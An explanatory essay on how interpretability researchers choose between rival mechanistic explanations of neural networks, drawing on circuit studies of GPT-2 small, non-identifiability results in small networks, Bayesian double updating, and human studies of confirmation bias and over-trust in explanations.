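# Choosing Between Explanations of a Neural Network by Plausibility, and the Risk of Confirmation Bias

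## Plausibility and evidence in explaining a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set during training, often millions or billions of them, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how such a network produces its outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms".

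More than one algorithm can often account for the same behaviour, and sometimes for the same experimental results. Researchers then have to choose between explanations, and they may choose the one that makes the most sense to them. This can be reasonable, but it becomes confirmation bias (the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of what one already expects) when they use an explanation's appeal in place of evidence.

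Three claims each need their own evidence: that an intuitive explanation can be wrong, that a test fails to exclude rival explanations, and that analysts in fact favour the intuitive explanation. For instance, a test that cannot distinguish between two explanations has that weakness whatever the person running it believes.

### The indirect object task

A standard test case is the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, does this. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. They measured the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences,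 and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small processes text in 12 layers. At each word, each layer produces lists of numbers, called the network's activations for that input. A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as a unit. Most of the components discussed here are attention heads, 12 to a layer, which move information from one position in the text to another. The layers also contain blocks of neurons called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the information at a single position.

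Looking at activations can reveal what information is present, but researchers have to intervene to test whether the network uses it. In patching, they replace an activation with the one from another input and see how the output changes. Suppose the model processes the sentence about Mary and John, and then the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. A researcher copies one head's activation from the second run into the first. If the logit difference drops sharply, the answer depended on information in the activation that was replaced. Wang and colleagues tested each head this way, using a version of patching that limits the change to chosen paths through the network. The logit difference fell sharply when they replaced any of three late heads, and rose sharply when they replaced either of two others, which had therefore been favouring the wrong name.

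Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the usual level of output. Wang and colleagues found the results of this method noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. That average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but removes information about which name occurred twice.

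With these tools they arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe produces a behaviour. With the other heads ablated, this circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

### What is computed, and where

Wang and colleagues proposed that the circuit carries out a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They assigned each step to a group of heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect the repetition, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) make later heads attend less to the repeated name, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

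A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which computation a network performs and which parts of the network perform it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call the computation the "what" and its location the "where". Two explanations of the same behaviour cannot both be true if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

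Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes how to test such a hypothesis. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables and pairs each variable with part of the network's activations. The researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm and the paired activations in the network, and checks whether both give the same output. If they do, that is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis.

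A single step in an explanation can itself have rival explanations. The S-Inhibition Heads steer later heads away from "John", and they could do this by transmitting either the name itself or the position where it first appeared. On ordinary sentences the two accounts predict the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore built altered sentences in which name and position conflict, and patched in the heads' activations from those sentences. Reversing the position information lowered the logit difference from its baseline of 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing the name information lowered it to 1.77. If the heads transmitted only one kind of information, reversing the other would have changed nothing. So the heads transmit both, and position has the larger effect. An analyst who favoured the name account and reversed only the name would have seen a large drop, and could easily have taken it as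 confirmation.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations pass the same test equally well. Méloux and colleagues found it even in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The central distinction is between plausibility and faithfulness, terms taken from the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Language models now also judge explanations, so plausibility extends to how convincing an explanation is to a model.

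An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model works, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. They also imagine a system that produces attribution maps, which are pictures or lists of scores showing how much each part of the input mattered to the output. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these maps, because a sensible-looking map indicates a correct answer, but the maps would contain no information about how the model works.

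They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility. People who could judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so will be inaccurate somewhere. How to measure faithfulness remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes a range of indirect measures whose results can vary across tasks and models.

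The three-step algorithm is very plausible. Wang and colleagues picked the task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", so the explanation was appealing before anyone ran an experiment. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the algorithm on sentences where it should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice and an algorithm that drops repeated names has nothing left to output. GPT-2 small still favoured Mary with about 89% confidence.

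The isolated circuit even outperformed the full model on these sentences, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which had cut the routes by which the circuit's heads could have detected the second "Mary", so the circuit always pushed towards the right answer. This is an interpretability illusion, an explanation that looks valid under a method but does not reflect the network's computation.

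The hypothesis did not fail entirely. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 when both names were repeated, as one would expect if repetition matters. When Nainani and colleagues searched for a circuit afresh on the new sentences, they found all the original components, with some added connections, so the claim about which components are involved held up better than the claim about what they do.

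### Where the analyst chooses

Researchers explaining a trained network decide which examples to look at, which component to study, what to call it, which test to run and when to stop. Plausibility can influence each of these decisions.

The choice of examples can greatly affect how well an explanation appears to fit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the published 26-head circuit with GPT-2 small, separately on sentences the model gets right and sentences it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit gave the model's answer in 99.5% of cases where the model was right, but only 15.2% where it was wrong. Because the model is nearly always right, an average over all sentences hides this failure. An analyst who looks only at successes has an explanation of how the task could be done, but it may not fully explain how this network does it.

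Choosing a component to study means guessing which kind of object produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads and did not analyse the MLPs, although the model could not do the task once they ablated every MLP after the first layer. Other researchers look for features, properties of the input that a neuron or a direction in activation space is supposed to represent. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means the part of the network and sometimes the property it represents, which confuses the "where" with the "what". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice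 of object as a hypothesis, because researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results.

Researchers tend to name a network's components early, and the names tend to stick. Wang and colleagues saw that three heads attended strongly to the right name, guessed that these heads copy whatever they attend to, and called them Name Mover Heads. Their tests supported the guess. The heads reproduced the input name among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for other names was weaker. Of the eight "Backup Name Mover Heads", which take over when the main ones are ablated, only four closely resemble Name Mover Heads, and one mostly copies the wrong name. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked a head in another small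 model that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token" head. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Choosing a test means choosing many settings that look like technicalities. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven of them on this same task and model, including the method of ablation, the measure of success and the size threshold, and took every setting from a published implementation. Of 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and each circuit gave a statement of where in the network the behaviour sits and how large the circuit is. Randomly chosen pairs of these statements disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement put the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common put it in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, but 27% of pairs still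 disagreed when size was held fixed and left out of the statement. The measure of success mattered most, but standardising it alone still left disagreement at 59.4%. These figures come from one task on one small model and may not carry over to others.

A test is also hard to interpret without a null baseline, the same analysis run on a system known to lack the mechanism, such as an untrained network. The explanation must also be able to fail the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from earlier work on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and a feature that researchers had associated with Texas became active before the answer. When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".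 If the feature had been unrelated to the state, the swap should not have produced that answer.

Researchers also have to decide when to stop testing an explanation. Wang and colleagues checked whether their circuit was complete by removing parts of it and comparing the damage with what the same removal did to the full model. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups at a time, suggested that nothing was missing. A third search, which looked for the most damaging sets, found mismatches as large as 87% of the original logit difference. If they had stopped before that search, the circuit would have looked much more complete. They also reported that they had omitted some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. Stopping can now be automated too. The AI research agent that Haklay and colleagues built ends its own investigation of a component when it returns a final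 hypothesis, after 4.5 rounds of experiments on average.

### Weighing a hypothesis against its rival

One hypothesis is that GPT-2 small drops the repeated name. A rival, made up for illustration, is that it drops whichever name came last. In every sentence template that Wang and colleagues used, the last name before the blank is also the repeated one. Both hypotheses therefore imply the right answer every time, so right answers on these templates give an analyst no reason to prefer one over the other.

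Probability theory has a simple rule for this situation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable the analyst considers the first hypothesis than the second before the test, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the test result is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is.

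Suppose the analyst considers only two hypotheses and starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the repeated-name rule, a confidence of 90%. The model then answers another ordinary sentence correctly. Both hypotheses predicted this equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 90%, as it would after a thousand such sentences. If the analyst instead counts the good fit as 5 to 1 evidence for the repeated-name rule, the odds become 45 to 1 and confidence rises to about 98%, although the analyst has learned nothing about which rule is right.

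Sentences that repeat both names distinguish the two rules, because the last-name rule still gives Mary while the repeated-name rule gives no answer. Suppose a clear preference for Mary has a probability of 0.8 under the last-name rule and 0.2 under the repeated-name rule, since some other part of the network might break the tie. If the network shows that preference, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. The odds in favor of the repeated-name rule fall to 2.25 to 1, and confidence in it falls to about 69%.

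The analyst in this example still prefers the intuitive hypothesis after an unfavourable result. This is acceptable, because a prior can rest on real knowledge, such as mechanisms that researchers have already found in similar networks, and some argue that plausibility itself deserves weight. The last-name rule has a problem too, because it does not explain the fall in the logit difference that Nainani and colleagues measured. The odds only compare these two hypotheses, and both may be wrong.

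The error is using the prior twice. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call this "double updating" and show how it works with a small model. A person starts with a belief of 3/4 in some claim, which is odds of 3 to 1. A clear signal that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false moves the odds to 6 to 1, or 6/7. The person then sees an ambiguous signal, which is equally probable either way and should be ignored. Because the claim already seems likely, the person reads this signal as favourable and counts it like the first, which moves the odds to 12 to 1, or 12/13. Someone who starts at 1/4 and sees the same two signals moves up to 2/5, then reads the ambiguous one as unfavourable and returns to 1/4, so the same evidence has moved the two people further apart.

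Evidence in interpretability is often ambiguous. Hu and colleagues note that the same effect of an intervention may fit different accounts of what a component does. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads, for example, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Taken alone, that could mean that the heads hardly matter or that other heads had taken over their function, and Wang and colleagues needed a further round of patching to find the backups. An analyst who expected the heads to be unimportant could have read the 5% as confirmation and become more confident in that view. The analyst should first ask how probable so small a drop would be if the heads did matter and had backups.

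## How people judge explanations that fit what they expect

Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, reports the best-known experiment on how people test their own guesses. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to find it. Each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said only whether the set fitted. He asked the students to announce a rule once they felt highly confident.

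The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right on their first announcement, and 22 announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing in intervals of two". Those 22 had tried fewer than four sets on average, compared with eight for the students who were right first time, and most of their sets fit the idea they already had. In 18 of the 22 cases, the wrong rule included the reason the student had given for the first set.

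One student tried 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. All of them fitted Wason's rule, and she announced that each number is two more than the last. After Wason told her this was wrong, she tried 2 6 10 and 1 50 99 and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. Her third rule, that the gaps are equal, was practically the same rule reworded, and her fourth was another version of it. She then tried 1 4 9, which has unequal gaps, and found the answer after 17 minutes.

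Wason considered other reasons for the errors. Number puzzles usually have one right answer, so students may not have looked for a second. The true rule may also have seemed too trivial to consider, in which case the task was hard partly because the false rules were more appealing.

### When testing expected cases works

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias is really a "positive test strategy", in which people check cases where they expect to find the property they are interested in. A student who thinks the rule is "increasing by two" makes a positive test by trying 6, 8, 10 and a negative test by trying 2, 4, 7, which that rule excludes.

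A positive test can expose a wrong guess only if the guess includes cases that the true rule excludes. In Wason's task, the guess was "numbers that increase by two" and the true rule was "increasing numbers". Every set that fit the guess also fit the rule, so positive tests could not reveal the mistake. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would have been too broad, and only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 could have shown it. People usually do not know whether their guess is too narrow or too broad.

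Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are often the better bet. Suppose a share p of all cases has the property, and the hypothesis picks out a group of the same size. The hypothesis then wrongly includes exactly as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. The wrong inclusions sit in a group of size p and the wrong omissions in a group of size 1 − p, so

chance that a positive test exposes an error ÷ chance that a negative test does = (1 − p) / p

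Suppose a unit in an image network responds strongly to 1% of images, and an analyst's description of it, "dog faces", also covers 1% of images. If half of all dog faces fail to activate the unit, then about one in 200 other images must activate it. The analyst is therefore 99 times as likely to find a counterexample in a picture of a dog face as in a picture of anything else. In this case, testing images that the analyst expects to activate the unit is the quickest way to find out that the description is wrong.

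The strategy fails when the description is too narrow. If the unit responds to all furry animals, every dog face will activate it, and an analyst who tests only dog faces will never learn that cats activate it too. The strategy also fails when a rival hypothesis predicts the same results, as with the ordinary sentences about Mary and John, where the likelihood ratio was 1.

Klayman and Ha describe a variation on Wason's task, run by Tweney and colleagues, that made people much more successful. The experimenters called sets that fitted the rule "DAX" and all others "MED". People treated these as two rules and looked for examples of each. They made even fewer negative tests than usual, but a positive test of one rule was in effect a negative test of the other. This suggests that having a definite second hypothesis may help more than resolving to look for contradictions.

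### Data scientists and explanation displays

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who, unlike Wason's students, had tools and training for the task. They gave 11 employees of a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994, along with one of two explanation tools. One tool showed a model that added up separate curves, one for each input, so users could inspect every curve. The other, SHAP, scored how much each input contributed to a more complex model's prediction.

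The researchers had built six common problems into the data and the questions. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed this problem. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

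Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real displays, and the rest saw versions with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. If people judged explanations by how well they fit common sense, the rearranged ones should have seemed less reasonable, but the two groups' ratings of the explanations did not differ detectably. Participants who saw the rearranged displays had less confidence in the underlying model, so they seem to have noticed something odd and blamed the model for it. They still rated the model as ready for use about as highly as the others did. One of them put together a story about an educated, married, full-time worker with a high income and concluded that it "makes actual sense".

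For each type of display, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis measured. Participants with more machine learning experience were less inclined to find the explanations reasonable, but the correlation was weak (−0.17).

The study by Kaur and colleagues is better evidence of over-trust than of confirmation bias. It did not compare participants' judgements with their prior expectations, and people who accept a scrambled display may trust the tool more than their own expectations.

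### Predicting what a unit responds to

Asking people to make predictions is a stricter test than asking how confident they are. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used predictions to test feature visualisations, synthetic images that show what a unit in an image network responds to. A program makes them by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Supporters believed that these images isolate what causes the response, whereas a photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur and a face, any of which could be the cause.

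The study used 323 crowdworkers, with 50 in each of the main experiment's five conditions. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit, then two copies of a photograph with a square patch covering a different place in each. They had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. They chose correctly 68% of the time with feature visualisations, 66 to 67% with simpler images, such as photographs that strongly activate the unit, and 60% with no reference images. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

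The two lead authors, who knew the task well, scored 69% with feature visualisations and 73% with photographs. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is least covered, regardless of the unit, scores 63%. The feature visualisations therefore contained some useful information, but no more than people could get from photographs.

The experiment covers one network and one kind of change to the image, and it measures how useful the images are, not how convincing they are. Still, an assumption many researchers shared about their own tool failed a direct test. Zimmermann and colleagues call the result "contrary to wide-spread community intuition".

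### Recent studies of AI users

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that an explanation's appeal is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated whether explanations helped them understand how a language model had reached its answer. They gave the lowest ratings to the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer, which they rated helpful in 56.5% of responses. They gave the highest ratings to explanations generated separately after the model had answered. The more an explanation convinced participants that an answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers.

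Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations make users more satisfied regardless of quality, so a satisfaction survey cannot distinguish a correct explanation from an empty one. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to identify the goal a trained agent was pursuing. Participants rated two explanation methods as similarly easy to use, although their accuracy differed by about 20% between the two. For one of those methods, however, participants' confidence on individual questions rose with their accuracy.

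People can also misjudge explanations when they don't already favour one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave 200 participants artificial data they could have no prior knowledge of, with explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants used the explanations to predict a simulated AI's decisions. Fewer people predicted well when the explanations were less correct, but not every drop in correctness affected understanding. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. An analyst who accepts a wrong explanation may therefore simply have failed to notice the error.

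Evidence on confirmation bias is mixed. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which mental-health professionals and students diagnosed a written case and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis. This may be reasonable, because someone whose diagnoses are usually right has good reason to think better of advice that agrees with them. Only trust beyond what their own accuracy justifies is bias, and the difference in trust does not show how much of it is excessive.

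*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested more directly whether people use explanations to support what they already believe. Participants found misaligned explanations useful, although these did not improve their accuracy. If they were using them to support existing beliefs, they should have changed their minds less often and become more confident than people who saw other explanations. The researchers found no strong evidence of this, because participants mostly kept their first answer whichever explanation they saw.

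Two further studies found that people shown AI explanations sometimes keep their first judgement and sometimes change it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that the longer participants spent forming their own view, the less likely the AI was to change it. But people with no prior knowledge of AI readily gave up a correct first choice for a misleading suggestion, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people judging news articles, found that AI explanations often reinforced participants' judgements but also helped them reconsider. Participants' confidence rose even when the AI disagreed with the reference labels.

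None of these participants chose between mechanistic hypotheses, and no published study appears to have measured how often interpretability researchers pick an intuitive hypothesis over a better-supported rival. Such a study would need networks with known mechanisms and evidence that favours the less intuitive of two hypotheses. It would also need a comparison group shown equally strong evidence for the intuitive hypothesis, because frequent errors in both groups might only mean that the task is hard. Results from ordinary users cannot replace such a study, because researchers have more training and can run further experiments, but also have a greater stake in their own hypotheses.

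### Orderly results from a known chip

Without that measurement, we can still ask what an analyst would see if a standard method gave the wrong impression. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

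Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn, which follows the same logic as ablating parts of a neural network. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, so an analyst might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations such as addition and are not specialised for any game.

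They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with what was on the screen. A few closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, and the graphs looked like those neuroscientists publish for brain cells. But none of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. Calling these transistors brightness detectors would have been wrong, even though the graphs were clear.

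Some results were correct. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few components detected the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another method correctly detected that the chip's registers, which hold data, influence its accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Together the methods still did not reveal how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

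Jonas and Kording knew how the chip worked and deliberately applied the methods naively, so their study tests the methods rather than the judgement of the people who use them. They warn against generalising from chips to brains, and the same caution applies to neural networks. They suggest that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Wang and colleagues used sentences about Mary and John that vary little except in the names, which is closer to repeating one operation than starting up a game is.

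Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. This is harder with neural networks because researchers cannot be sure which algorithm an ordinarily trained network has learned. If they force a network to use a particular algorithm, it may not resemble ordinary ones.

### Selected examples and untested stories

Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition. They give the example of the bell curve, where most points lie near the centre in one dimension. In many dimensions, nearly all the points lie in a thin shell some distance from the centre, though people expect them to stay near it. A neural network's activations typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so intuitions from one or two dimensions may mislead in the same way.

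Morcos and Leavitt mainly criticize researchers for often failing to state a hypothesis precisely enough for any result to contradict it. Striking pictures make this worse, because they create a feeling of understanding whether or not they are accurate. Looking through them can become "a Rorschach test for a researcher, reinforcing their biases". Morcos and Leavitt also say that researchers too rarely verify their methods, measure their results or test whether explanations help people. They still consider intuition essential for building understanding, and they prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one when all else is equal. Their evidence comes from case studies, chiefly of attribution maps, so it shows that intuition has misled researchers but not how often.

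Critics within AI safety research have objected to how researchers select examples. The feature visualisations in prominent papers are much easier to describe than ones picked at random from a large network. A network also has so many units that a search will turn up some convincing ones by luck. If one unit in a hundred looks like a clean detector of something by coincidence, a researcher who looks through 5,000 units will find about 50 of these. The critics say that researchers have built explanations of circuits from such units without allowing for how many candidates they had to choose from.

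Researchers have also often studied tasks simple enough for a person to guess the mechanism. Wang and colleagues, for example, picked a task with an interpretable algorithm. Intuitive guesses may work for such tasks and still fail on those that people need neural networks for, where nobody can write down a solution in advance.

The critics praise Wang and colleagues' ablation tests, and they accept exploratory research as long as researchers present it as exploratory. Some early circuit researchers had already acknowledged that explanations built this way may not generalise.

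In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw five photographs and four synthetic images for each unit chose correctly 67% of the time, the same as those who saw only photographs. Defenders of feature visualisation say that nobody recommends using it alone, and they expect the two kinds of image to work best together. Their reasoning is that several features may appear together in all the photographs that activate a unit, and a synthetic image can help show which of them matters.

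## How many mechanisms fit the same network

To compare an intuitive hypothesis with its rivals, an analyst first has to list the rivals. Nobody can list every candidate for a full-sized language model, but a computer can for a very small network. Méloux and colleagues did this for a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

Several combinations of simpler logical operations, called gates, compute XOR. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, then outputs 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds. These algorithms always give the same answers, so an analyst has to look inside the network to find out which one it uses, if any.

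### Every explanation of a tiny network

The XOR network had two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways.

In the circuit-first search, they ran each possible circuit alone, with every other neuron and connection removed. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer on all the test data. They then interpreted each of the 85 by assigning a gate to every neuron. This meant choosing a cut-off for the neuron's activation, so that values above it counted as 1 and values below it as 0. An interpretation was consistent if each gate, applied to the 0s and 1s assigned to the neurons before it, gave the value assigned to its own neuron. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

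In the algorithm-first search, the researchers started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. Each mapping from steps to neurons needed a perfect score on interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how often copying activations between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each.

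Some of the extra interpretations arise because the analyst has to sort a neuron's activations into two groups even when the neuron distinguishes three cases. In a second XOR network, one circuit had 24 interpretations. In half of them, a certain neuron computes "not both inputs are 1", and in the other half it computes "neither input is 1". Its activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. A cut-off of −0.003 separates "both" from the other two cases, while a cut-off of 0.321 separates "neither" from the other two. Both interpretations work because a neighbouring neuron can take on the remaining role.

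The totals count some similar algorithms separately. For example, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" both fit this second network. Swapping the 0s and 1s at the intermediate steps turns one into the other, so many people would call them one mechanism. However, the circuit-first search also missed some candidates because it never considered gates spread over several neurons.

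Méloux and colleagues then trained many more networks on simple gates. As the middle layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanations. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

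The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, probably because it had less spare capacity. It kept falling up to four gates, with no clear change after that. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks, which should reduce the number of explanations, but they are also much larger, which should increase it. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

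Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation, or the sparsest circuit (the one that leaves out the most of the network), did not narrow the options to one. The circuit with 24 interpretations was among the 12 sparsest of the 59 in its network, and picking it would have settled where the computation happens but not what that computation is. They also ask why an analyst should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron.

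They could not run a full count on a larger network, but they found a counterexample. They trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s and examined only its last few layers, which had three neurons each. Those layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. They acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, and that an explanation need not be unique for people who only want it to predict or control behaviour.

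### Rivals inside a language model

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, so nobody could test every possible circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a circuit that does the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections already found.

They obtained two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each favoured the right name in every test sentence when all other connections were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the connections in either. Removing either circuit from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, so both also passed a removal test. Further searches brought the total to 20 circuits. Chen and colleagues found one with only three connections, and they could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

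They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to perform a task, and that researchers should stop calling it *the* mechanism. But an optimised search might also assemble a circuit that can do the task even though the full model doesn't rely on it. Setting everything else to zero makes this more of a concern, because the model never normally runs in that state. In the removal test, the model failed without the first circuit, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. If the second circuit were a fully independent mechanism, one might expect it to have kept the model working.

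Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, avoided this kind of search by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). When Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a question about who the main character is, the model answered "Simba". Patching 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer to any question.

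A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tried them all on each question in three small language models. Among questions where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. For some questions a single neuron was enough. Finding that "these 12 neurons" change an answer therefore shows one way to change it, and other neurons may change it equally well. These non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing the data.

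In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model had to choose between two cities as a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the preference. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, and Yavuz found no evidence that they held information specific to any one question. An analyst who had run only the usual tests, zeroing the selected neurons and comparing them with random ones, might reasonably have concluded that the 12 neurons store facts about capitals.

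### Circuits that several tasks need

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the same problem on a larger scale. They studied six tasks, including addition, the indirect object task and science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured consistency, which is how much the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specificity, which is how much more a circuit matters to its own task than to others.

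For each example, they selected the 10% of parts that an automatic method scored as most important. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples. When the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent, and a median of 88.6% of each example's selected parts belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were barely specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did.

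The result was reversed when the parts were individual neurons. Removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's, but a median of only 3.9% of each example's neurons belonged to the task's circuit. On the indirect object task, however, removing the neuron circuit made no difference to accuracy.

An analyst could find a set of components that appears in nearly every addition problem, show that removing it ruins addition, and call it the addition circuit, even though the model also relies on it to answer science questions. In one model, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks, which may do general-purpose work. The analyst could catch the error by testing the circuit on unrelated tasks, but would still not know what the shared components do.

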